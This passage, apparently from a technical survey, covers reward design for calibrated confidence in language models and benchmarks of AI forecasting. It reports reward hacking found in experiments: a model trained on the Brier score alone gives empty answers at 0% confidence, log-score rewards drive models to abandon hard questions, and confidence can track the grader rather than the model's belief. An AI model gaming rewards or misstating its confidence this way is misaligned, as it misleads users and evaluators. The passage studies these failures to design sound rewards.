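The accuracy and Brier terms of the reward might conflict, because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. If the Brier score were the whole reward, no strategy could score higher. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for accuracy and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy was zero and its Brier score was perfect.

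With the correctness term included, the strategy no longer works. The expected Brier score of a report $q$ is $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the best report is $q=p$, and the expected reward is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average, one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, and one that is sure to be wrong earns 0. (Any particular answer is simply right or wrong. Here $p$ is the frequency of right answers among the cases that the model cannot tell apart.)

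RLCR still favours guessing over not answering, because $p^2$ is never negative, but it changes the confidence that the model reports. Asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the model trained only for correctness gave a wrong name with 100% confidence, while the RLCR model gave a wrong name with 25% confidence. Such training is unlikely to stop models from making up answers, because it rewards them for doing so and labelling the answers as doubtful.

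RLCR also gives the model little incentive to improve on the hardest questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under the plain correctness reward.

### Why the log score can fail

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer plus the log score of the stated confidence. The log score is strictly proper, so the best report is again $q=p$. The expected reward is then

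$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)=p-H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the probability $p$ in natural logarithms. This quantity is 0 when the answer is sure to be wrong. It falls to −0.31 at 27%, is still −0.19 at 50%, and climbs back to 0 only at about 65%. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance therefore earns more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0%.

To see which scores are safe, let $\lambda$ be the reward for a right answer and $S(q,c)$ the penalty on the confidence. For a fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line in $p$, and its slope is the difference between what a right answer and a wrong answer earn at that report. As in Savage's construction, this line is a tangent to the curve of expected rewards from honest reports. The curve never falls, and so never favours a less likely answer, if and only if

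$$S(p,1)-S(p,0)\le\lambda\quad\text{for every }p.$$

A wrong answer must never earn more than a right answer given with the same confidence $p$. Under the Brier score, a wrong answer scores $1-2p$ more than a right one. This difference never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 for correctness is just enough. Under the log score, the difference is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ nears zero. At a stated confidence of 1%, a right answer earns $1+\ln 0.01=-3.6$ and a wrong one earns −0.01. With a larger reward for correctness, the problem starts at a lower probability but still occurs.

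Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task where the model saw a few draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. Under the log score, the model almost always gave an invalid option with a confidence of 0. Under the Brier score, it made real predictions, with an accuracy of 34.4% and a calibration error of 0.02. However, the prompt had told the model that it could give the invalid option with confidence 0 if it was really unsure.

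### The HotpotQA experiment

For the main experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually require combining facts from two paragraphs. The eight paragraphs supplied with each question included both relevant ones for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model could answer some questions from the text but could only guess at others. The training algorithm sampled 32 responses to each question and adjusted the model to make those with above-average rewards more likely.

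The comparisons included the untrained base model and a model trained for correctness alone, which had to state a confidence only when tested. The researchers also computed the average token probability of the second model's answers and trained a separate seven-billion-parameter classifier to predict which answers were right. The first four columns of the table give results on HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present. The other columns give averages over six unfamiliar tests of trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

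| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Brier, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The same, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| The same, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
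| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The difference in accuracy between RLCR and the correctness reward on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error of about ±3 percentage points. The correctness-only model was wrong on 37% of the questions, and its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.37, the same scores it would get if it reported 100% confidence in every answer.

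RLCR's calibration error of 0.03 is impressive, but its Brier score of 0.21 is only modestly better than the 0.235 it would get by always reporting its average accuracy of 62.1%. The gain was larger on held-out questions with some paragraphs missing, where RLCR scored 0.19, against 0.247 for a constant report, and had an AUROC of 0.80. The model had evidently learned to detect when the text didn't contain the answer.

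Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained only for correctness to write the same kind of uncertainty analysis before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

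### What an error of 0.21 means

On the six unfamiliar tests, RLCR's calibration error averaged 0.21, less than half the correctness-only model's 0.46 but still large. The errors also ran in different directions on different tests. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the model got 12.1% right with a calibration error of 0.34. With so few right answers, most of that error must be overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA it got 91.3% right with an error of 0.30, most of which must be underconfidence. If the errors within each test all ran the same way, the model's confidence averaged about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. It was more confident on the easier test, but not by nearly enough, as if it had carried over a general level of confidence from its training.

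Assigning the same probability to every question on all six tests, equal to the model's average accuracy, would give a Brier score of 0.25. Assigning each question the model's accuracy on that test would give 0.17. RLCR scored 0.21. A user with a few hundred marked answers from their own task would therefore do better to report the accuracy measured on those answers than the model's stated confidence. Using the answers to rescale the confidence would be better still, because the confidence carries some information about individual questions. The confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 over the six tests, compared with 0.58 for the classifier.

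The results on mathematics were less favourable to RLCR. Damani and colleagues trained the same base model on 15,000 problems with numerical answers and tested it on three sets of mathematical problems. RLCR reached an accuracy of 72.7% and a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the correctness reward. But the separate classifier also had a calibration error of 0.10, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR.

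RLCR matched the classifier when it started from a model already trained on 500 examples of specific criticism written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. This version had an error of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.78. On other subjects its accuracy dropped to 43.8%, partly because it had learned to put arbitrary numbers where the answer should go. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

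The size of the gain also depends on the model. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had a calibration error of 0.38 when trained with the correctness reward and 0.09 when trained with RLCR. For the newer Qwen3-8B, the error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Rewards for the confidence alone

Other methods train only the model's stated confidence, not its answers. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that Stangel and colleagues had proposed in *Rewarding Doubt*. The reward is the log score of the stated confidence $q$, with $q$ kept away from 0 and 1 and the result rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. It has no separate term for correctness, so a wrong answer with minimal confidence earns as much as a correct answer with maximal confidence.

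The reward is therefore suitable only if something else determines the answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues alternate it with training on examples of correct diagnoses. Damani and colleagues tested another safeguard, applying a Brier reward only to the part of the text that discusses and states the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% on HotpotQA, and the calibration error was 0.08, so the model's confidence roughly matched how often it was right. But the AUROC was only 0.53, which means its confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

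ConfTuner, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, introduced, does without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and a program marks the answer. The model then computes a probability $w_i$ for each percentage $i$ from 0 to 100 that it could write next. The training loss is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(c-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

the Brier score that the model would receive on average if it drew its report at random from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning has to estimate this average from samples, whereas here the program calculates it exactly. Training on 2,000 questions took four minutes on four graphics processors.

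On HotpotQA, the calibration error of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.48 to 0.04, and that of a similar Ministral model fell from 0.68 to 0.10. A Qwen model's error fell only from 0.63 to 0.42, although the loss has the same optimum for all three models (apart from a coarser scale of ten levels for Qwen and Ministral). Accuracy sometimes fell too, from 36.2% to 33.2% for the Llama model, even though the loss does not favor wrong answers.

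### Which rewards favour both accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues also trained a model on HotpotQA with correctness plus the log score. It didn't collapse, and its accuracy of 59.5% was close to RLCR's 62.1%. They concluded that the flaw might not matter in practice for many datasets. However, every HotpotQA question in this comparison came with both relevant paragraphs, and a model that had learned to give up on hard questions would do so mainly when paragraphs were missing.

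Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, looked there and found the problem. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with various rewards and sorted the test questions by difficulty. These are the accuracies on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
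|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus the log score divided by ln 202 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

With a doubled Brier score, the expected reward for an honest report is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below the break-even point of one half. The log score's break-even point is about 65%. The log-score reward, which has the higher break-even point, did more damage, and both rewards did proportionally more damage on harder questions, as the theory predicts.

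The theory predicts poorly how much accuracy a given model will give up, though. On one set of mathematical problems, both rewards drove accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty, although the model trained for correctness got 53% of the easy problems right. On another set, where the model trained for correctness got 32% of the hard problems right, doubling the Brier score made almost no difference. A model can only give up selectively if it can tell which questions are hard, and the reward can only reinforce this behavior once the model happens to try it during training.

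As the last row of the table shows, dividing the log score by $\ln 202$ ensures that a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one at any stated confidence above 1/203, or about 0.5%. A developer can then forbid reports below that level, so that this holds for every allowed report.

Tan and colleagues also describe the whole family of safe rewards. The construction uses a kind of quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. Answering has a positive expected score exactly when the probability $p$ of being right exceeds $t$. The model answers whenever its stated confidence $q$ exceeds $t$, and its reward is a weighted average of its scores over many quizzes with different thresholds $t$. Whatever the weights, this reward favours both honest confidence and the most likely answer. Every reward that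 favours both has this form, possibly with one constant added for right answers and another, no larger, added for wrong ones. RLCR is the case with weight $2(1-t)$, where a right answer scores $\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=2q-q^2$ and a wrong one scores $-\int_0^q 2t\,dt=-q^2$. This result is the counterpart, for a model that chooses its own answers, of Schervish's link between scoring rules and decisions.

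All the strictly safe rewards have the same optimum, but they penalize mistakes differently. The Brier score penalizes overstating a probability by ten points as much as understating it by ten. Other weights penalize one error more than the other, and in the experiments the models' remaining errors tended to be in the direction that was penalized less. A developer who minds overconfidence more than underconfidence could therefore choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more.

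The flatness of RLCR's reward near zero seems to have had little effect on accuracy. This model was less accurate when trained with RLCR than with the correctness reward in nine of the ten groups of questions that Tan and colleagues tested, but never by more than about two percentage points.

### Why the spread of reports is not the model's uncertainty

A model can state 60% confidence in an answer on one occasion and 80% in the same answer on another. Under the rewards in this section, the spread of these reports does not measure how uncertain the model is.

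Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, and the model's sampled reports have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Their expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p)+(m-p)^2+s^2.$$

The last term penalizes only variation. If $p$ is 70%, a model that always outputs 70% has an expected score of 0.21. One that outputs 50% half the time and 90% the other half has the right average but an expected score of 0.25. Li and colleagues prove the same for ConfTuner, whose loss is a weighted average of the scores of the possible reports and is minimized by putting all the weight on the best report. At the optimum, the model outputs "50%" every time for an answer it is completely unsure of and "100%" every time for one it is sure of, so the spread is zero in both cases.

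Any remaining spread is a sign of unfinished training or of differences between chains of reasoning. When Damani and colleagues held the answer fixed and sampled the analysis repeatedly, the reported probabilities usually varied little. Averaging them improved the Brier score slightly because it removes part of $s^2$. The probabilities varied more when the model reasoned afresh each time, but then it could also reach different answers, which should have different probabilities.

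The same argument applies to the answers. If the best answer has a 40% chance of being correct and the next best has a 35% chance, the model maximizes its expected RLCR reward by always giving the best answer. Its sampled confidence would then be 100%, while its stated confidence would correctly be 40%. Such training can therefore improve stated confidence while making sampled confidence useless.

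*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the model to write several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score across all the answers. If the model gives $K$ answers and reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct adds $p-p(1-p)/K$ to the expected reward. This quantity rises with $p$, so the reward still favors answers that are more likely to be correct. On a set of medical diagnoses where several answers could be right, the average number of correct answers in a set was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for repeated samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. However, the accuracy of a single chosen answer fell from 55% to 43%. On programming problems both measures improved, with single-answer accuracy rising from 27% to 48%.

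### Reporting a belief or predicting a mark

A Brier-score reward trains a model to match its stated confidence to how often a marking program accepts its answers, which doesn't require the model to report its beliefs honestly. One of Damani and colleagues' test questions asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 40%. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", and the program accepts only an exact match. A model that was certain Sernas was French, but had learned that the reference answer is often a longer phrase, would maximize its expected reward by reporting a low confidence. That number would forecast the mark well but misrepresent the model's belief about Sernas. Tan and colleagues likewise warn that marking errors may affect the trained confidence.

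Several results fit the idea that training mostly draws on information already in the model. Li and colleagues froze the Llama model and trained only a single output layer, initialized with the model's own word representations. This gave a calibration error of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.74 on HotpotQA, nearly the same as training the model itself. Two thousand examples are also too few to teach a model much about the world. But the information need not be a belief about the particular answer, as the discussion of probes showed. When the model had to state its confidence before answering, its AUROC on HotpotQA fell only from 0.74 to 0.73, so most of the information it used there came from the question. On arithmetic problems, the AUROC fell further, from 0.70 to 0.62.

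Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on school mathematics and tested it on HotpotQA. Its calibration error was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model, but its AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.66. The model had become less confident overall without getting any better at picking out its mistakes. If training had simply taught it to report its beliefs, that skill should have carried over to any subject on which it has beliefs. RLCR was better at picking out mistakes on unfamiliar tasks, where its AUROC was higher than that of the untrained model or the classifiers. Damani and colleagues suggest that it helps to use the same network for the answer and the confidence, or to have the confidence adapt continually as the answers improve. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

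ConfTuner can also train one model to state its confidence in another model's answers. The Llama model learned to do this for GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and its average calibration error over five tests was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own reports. Llama was also slightly better at ranking the answers. It may have been reporting its own opinion of each answer, or it may have learned which kinds of question GPT-4o gets wrong, but it cannot have been reporting GPT-4o's beliefs. The loss does not distinguish between the two possible explanations.

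On ordinary questions with accurate marking, a model's belief about the answer and its forecast of the mark will nearly always agree, so better calibration scores can't show which one it is reporting. An experimenter could separate them by training with a marking program that makes a known, systematic mistake, such as rejecting every correct answer that contains a date. In theory, the model's stated confidence in such answers would fall towards zero, if it can recognize them. To find out whether its belief had also changed, the experimenter would then ask the same model, in different words and without marking the reply, how likely it is that the event happened on that date.

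## Scoring model forecasts of real events

To score a forecast of next month's interest rates, someone has to record the forecast, wait for the event, and make sure the forecaster could not learn the outcome early. Halawi and colleagues avoided the wait in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) by using questions that had already resolved. Their system combined news retrieval with structured reasoning and, according to *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), approached the accuracy of a human crowd. Most of the current evidence comes from two live tests: ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

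### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are market questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the traders' probability. The rest are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and data series such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, the organisers build the question set ten days before the forecasts are due and include each market's price on that day, and entrants submit their probabilities by the due date, before anyone knows the outcomes.

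Entrants join in different months and answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. On market questions, ForecastBench therefore subtracts the market's own squared error. If $q$ is the stated probability, $m$ the market price on the due date and $y$ the outcome, the adjusted score is

$$(q-y)^2-(m-y)^2.$$

Lower adjusted scores are better, and zero means the forecaster did as well as the market. Suppose the market probability is 90%, a forecaster gives 80%, and the event happens. The adjusted score is $0.04-0.01=0.03$. If the market probability is 50%, the forecaster gives 60%, and the event happens, it is $0.16-0.25=-0.09$. The forecaster has a worse raw score in the second case but a better adjusted one, because the second question was harder, as measured by the market's raw score. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the forecaster's reported probability, so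 the rule is still strictly proper.

On its separate board for models without tools, ForecastBench estimates the difficulty of market questions from the forecasters' results. It models each Brier score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question. A question on which everyone does badly gets a high number, so forecasters don't lose rank for answering it.

The leaderboard shows a rescaled figure, the Brier Index. To calculate it, ForecastBench adds the market's average squared error $C$ back to the adjusted score, takes the square root, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that 50 is equivalent to always saying 50% and 100 to perfect foresight. The index is easy to read but can mislead when people compare scores from different dates. ForecastBench's human benchmark is a group of superforecasters,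 people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, who answered once, in July 2024. Their adjusted score on market questions has stayed at −0.0173, but Dominus found that their index on those questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because $C$ had risen by more than a third.

### How FutureEval compares bots with professionals

FutureEval is a series of tournaments for bots, programs that use language models to forecast without human help. In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots could not copy them. It combined the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, taking each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. It picked the bots by their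 results on the questions the professionals had not answered, because a team picked by results on the shared questions would have included bots that had merely been lucky on them.

The scores build on the log score. Let $q_B$ and $q_P$ be the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is

$$100\ln\frac{q_B}{q_P}.$$

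The score is zero if the two teams gave the same probability and negative if the professionals gave the higher one. A score of −20 corresponds to a bot team forecast of 57% against the professionals' 70%, and a score of −1.25 to 69% against 70%. Metaculus ranks individual bots by peer scores, which average the same kind of comparison across all other participants.

The table gives the bot team's results, with the 95% intervals that Metaculus published for the first five tournaments. The interval for summer 2026 was calculated from the published average and p-value.

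| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

### Where models stood at the end of 2026

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model on ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several entries were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading entry, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 against the hypothesis of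 equal accuracy, and it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reported that AIs also took second and fifth place, and that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. But the humans who enter are not necessarily the best in the world. Points also go to those who stay closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news at any hour. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with a rival AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results.

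Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the stricter comparison, in which the professionals outscored the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question. The difference was not statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot.

A p-value of 0.935 does not show that the two teams are equally good. It implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a six-point lead for either the professionals or the bots. To show that the teams are about equal, the confidence interval would have to fit inside a margin fixed in advance, say two points either way. That would take about ten times as many questions, even if the observed difference were exactly zero. The results do establish that the 20-point gap of 2025 has gone.

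ForecastBench's claim of parity is weaker in one respect, because the superforecasters and the newer systems never answered the same market questions. The superforecasters' record comes from 57 resolved market questions in a single 2024 round, and ForecastBench compares them with newer systems by measuring both against the market price. This assumes that beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute says its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

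### Whose forecast it is

Most of the leading entries are systems built around one or more language models. Cassi AI's program writes sub-questions and search queries, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model turn their reasoning into a final number. Metaculus' *FutureEval* overview estimates that good software around a model helps about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. Most winning bots combine several forecasts, adjust the result for calibration, and keep it between a minimum and a maximum.

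When software combines forecasts from several models, the final probability may be one that no model produced. For example, if three models output 60%, 70% and 90%, the software might take the median and move it further from 50%, to 74%. A good score for the 74% is evidence about the whole system, and that number is hard to interpret as any one model's belief.

Limiting how extreme the final forecast can be may improve the score even when the models' own probabilities are right, because some outcomes are recorded incorrectly. Suppose 3% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round. If a forecaster is rightly 99% sure of an event, the probability of a recorded "yes" is $0.99\times0.97+0.01\times0.03$, or about 96%, and reporting that number gives the best expected score under a proper rule. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, prove a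 similar result for the log score and cite error rates of 1% to 5% for questions resolved by automated search.

Metaculus also runs a fairer test of the models alone, in which dozens of bots use the same prompt. Each model has to give the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer before it gives a probability. The prompt does not mention a scoring rule. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 came first among these bots. None of them reached the top ten of the full tournament, although at least one had in each earlier season. These results still depend on the prompt as well as the model, because the prompt includes a statement that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

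### Outcomes that leak into tests on past questions

Live tests are slow, so researchers often run backtests, in which a model forecasts past events using only information from before a chosen date. Paleka and colleagues found three ways the outcome can leak into these tests.

The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A researcher running a backtest in 2025 can include this question only because the answer is already known to be no, so a model that knows the date of the test can deduce the answer. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another dataset. If a model that would otherwise score 0.18 gets 3.8% of its questions exactly right by deduction, its average Brier score improves by about 0.007.

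Search engines can also leak later information when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to dates before October 2024, and found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. Even correctly dated pages can be a problem, because modern search engines use later information to rank them. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

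Finally, a model's training data may include material from after its developer's stated cutoff. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no information from after October 2023. When a prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the date might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. Such leaks do more harm when developers use past questions for training as well as testing.

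Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, block the search leak by letting models read only a fixed archive of Reddit posts, filtered by the exact time of posting. Retrieval still improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine open models they tested, and Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.234 to 0.179. So earlier gains from retrieval were probably not all due to leaks. But the procedure for choosing the 216 questions scored how strongly the archive supported the actual outcome, which may have favoured questions where reading the archive helps.

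A live test needs no such precautions, provided that nobody can change a forecast after the deadline. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's Foresight Arena lets outsiders check this. Before the deadline, each entrant publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts combined with a secret number. After the deadline, the entrant reveals the forecasts and the number, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint. A changed forecast would not match the published fingerprint, and competitors cannot read the forecasts before they are revealed.

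### Copied market prices

A forecaster with access to a good market price can score well by repeating it. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes this point in *Not So Fast*, its reply to the claim of parity between models and superforecasters. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given. The model may have copied the prices, but the correlation would be the same if it had independently agreed with the market.

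Dominus calculated that an entrant who submitted the price in the question unchanged would score 70.9 on the Brier Index for market questions. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Most of their apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

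In August 2026, the leading entries scored higher than copying the market price would have, the superforecasters by 4.7 index points and Cassi's system by 5.7. The superforecasters had seen market prices too. Dominus also tested 527 entries against the price on the due date, which is ten days more recent than the price in the question. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the market in a test without the correction. Omitting it is reasonable for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. Cassi's system beat the superforecasters by 0.005 in adjusted Brier score, but the 95% interval around each score was more than 0.03 wide.

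Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the market price and measuring how much the model's forecast improves on it. ForecastBench's adjusted score for market questions comes close to this. Measuring improvement on the price tests something narrower than whether the model could have produced the forecast alone, but the improvement is probably what matters to someone who can already look up the price.

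### What a Brier score needs beside it

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search tools or market prices. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216, and the best of these models, Claude Opus 4.1, improved on that base rate by 15%. It improved by 27% on the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but that is a weaker baseline because the outcomes were not evenly split. The small Qwen 7B model scored 0.234, which is better than always saying 50% but significantly worse than the base rate.

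The comparison slightly favors the base rate, because its frequency comes from the same outcomes that the models were trying to predict. Its score also varies with the question set. Ye and colleagues drew their questions from a pool in which 83% of the resolved Polymarket questions ended in "no". A constant forecast of 17% would score 0.14 on those resolved questions.

The Polymarket scores may also partly reflect recall of outcomes from training data. The study describes the later questions as falling after the training cutoffs of all four Claude models, but it lists three of those cutoffs as between July 2025 and January 2026, after the date that separates the earlier and later questions. Only Opus 4.1's cutoff, in March 2025, comes before that date. Opus 4.1 had the best score of the four, so recall probably doesn't explain the result.

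Even on a fixed set of questions, an average Brier score gives more weight to some skills than others. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts perfectly which rare events will happen and says 50% on the other questions averages 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but lowers the Brier score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. Someone who wants early warning of disasters would prefer the first.

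The mix of topics matters for the same reason. In the ForecastBench question bank that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. Skill at extrapolating counts from that database may be weak evidence of skill at judging whether a government will fall. Good Judgment similarly complains that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered largely by consulting the right data.

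### Correlated questions and small samples

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 in Brier score over the market. An advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. These figures treat the questions as independent, and questions about the same months of history seldom are. With $n$ questions and a correlation of $\rho$ between the score differences on any two of them, the average is only as precise as one from

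$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. If $\rho$ is 0.05, then 350 questions are worth 19, and no number of further questions would be worth more than 20.

Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions written in September 2024 about American politics in 2025, many of which depended on who won the November presidential election. Suppose there are 20 such questions, each with a 90% chance of "yes" if the Republicans win and 10% if the Democrats do, and each party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Another forecaster assumes a Republican win and says 90% every time, for an expected score of 0.09 if the guess is right and 0.73 if it is wrong, or 0.41 on average. In the half of cases where the guess is right, the questions will seem to provide 20 pieces of evidence for the worse forecaster.

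More questions from the same period would not help much. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods, with forecasts made at different dates, so that no single event affects every period. A forecaster who bets everything on one election would then need to be lucky in several periods to score well.

### Why prizes for first place reward exaggeration

A forecaster who wants to finish first is not trying to get the best expected score, so a proper rule no longer guarantees honesty.

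Suppose ten entrants all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize, with ties broken at random. If all of them report 60%, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one reports 61%, that entrant wins whenever the event happens, so their chance of winning rises to 60%, while their expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001. If the others exaggerate too, the entrant has to report a still higher probability to beat them. Reporting 100% gives an expected Brier score of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for reporting 60%.

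Once the other nine entrants report 100%, an entrant who does the same ties with them whatever happens and has a 10% chance of the prize. An entrant who stays at 60% has a 40% chance, because they win outright if the event doesn't happen. The contest therefore rewards being right when few others are. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who described using this strategy. The winner chose answers to maximise their chance of winning, which they estimated by weighing how likely a set of answers was to be right against how many competitors would give similar ones.

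Correlated questions make the gamble more effective, because one correct guess can win a whole contest. In the election example, the forecaster who bets on the Republicans has about a 49% chance of beating all the honest forecasters, however many there are.

Developers can create the same pressure without offering a prize, by testing many models and keeping the one with the best score. If some models happen to be overconfident in one direction and some in the other, the group whose direction matches events will lead the ranking. Paleka and colleagues think it is unclear whether current models are consistent enough in their assumptions for this to happen often. But selection exaggerates the winner's skill even when no model is overconfident. Among 100 equally good models whose average Brier scores have independent standard errors of 0.01, the best will appear about 0.025 better than it is,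 which is more than the superforecasters' margin over the market.

Paying each entrant according to their own score restores the incentive to forecast honestly, as long as entrants care only about the expected amount. The Metaculus Cup partly does this by dividing its $5,000 for human entrants in proportion to points. But a share of a prize cannot be negative, so someone with hardly any points has little to lose by betting on an unlikely outcome.

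### Conditional forecasts and causal claims

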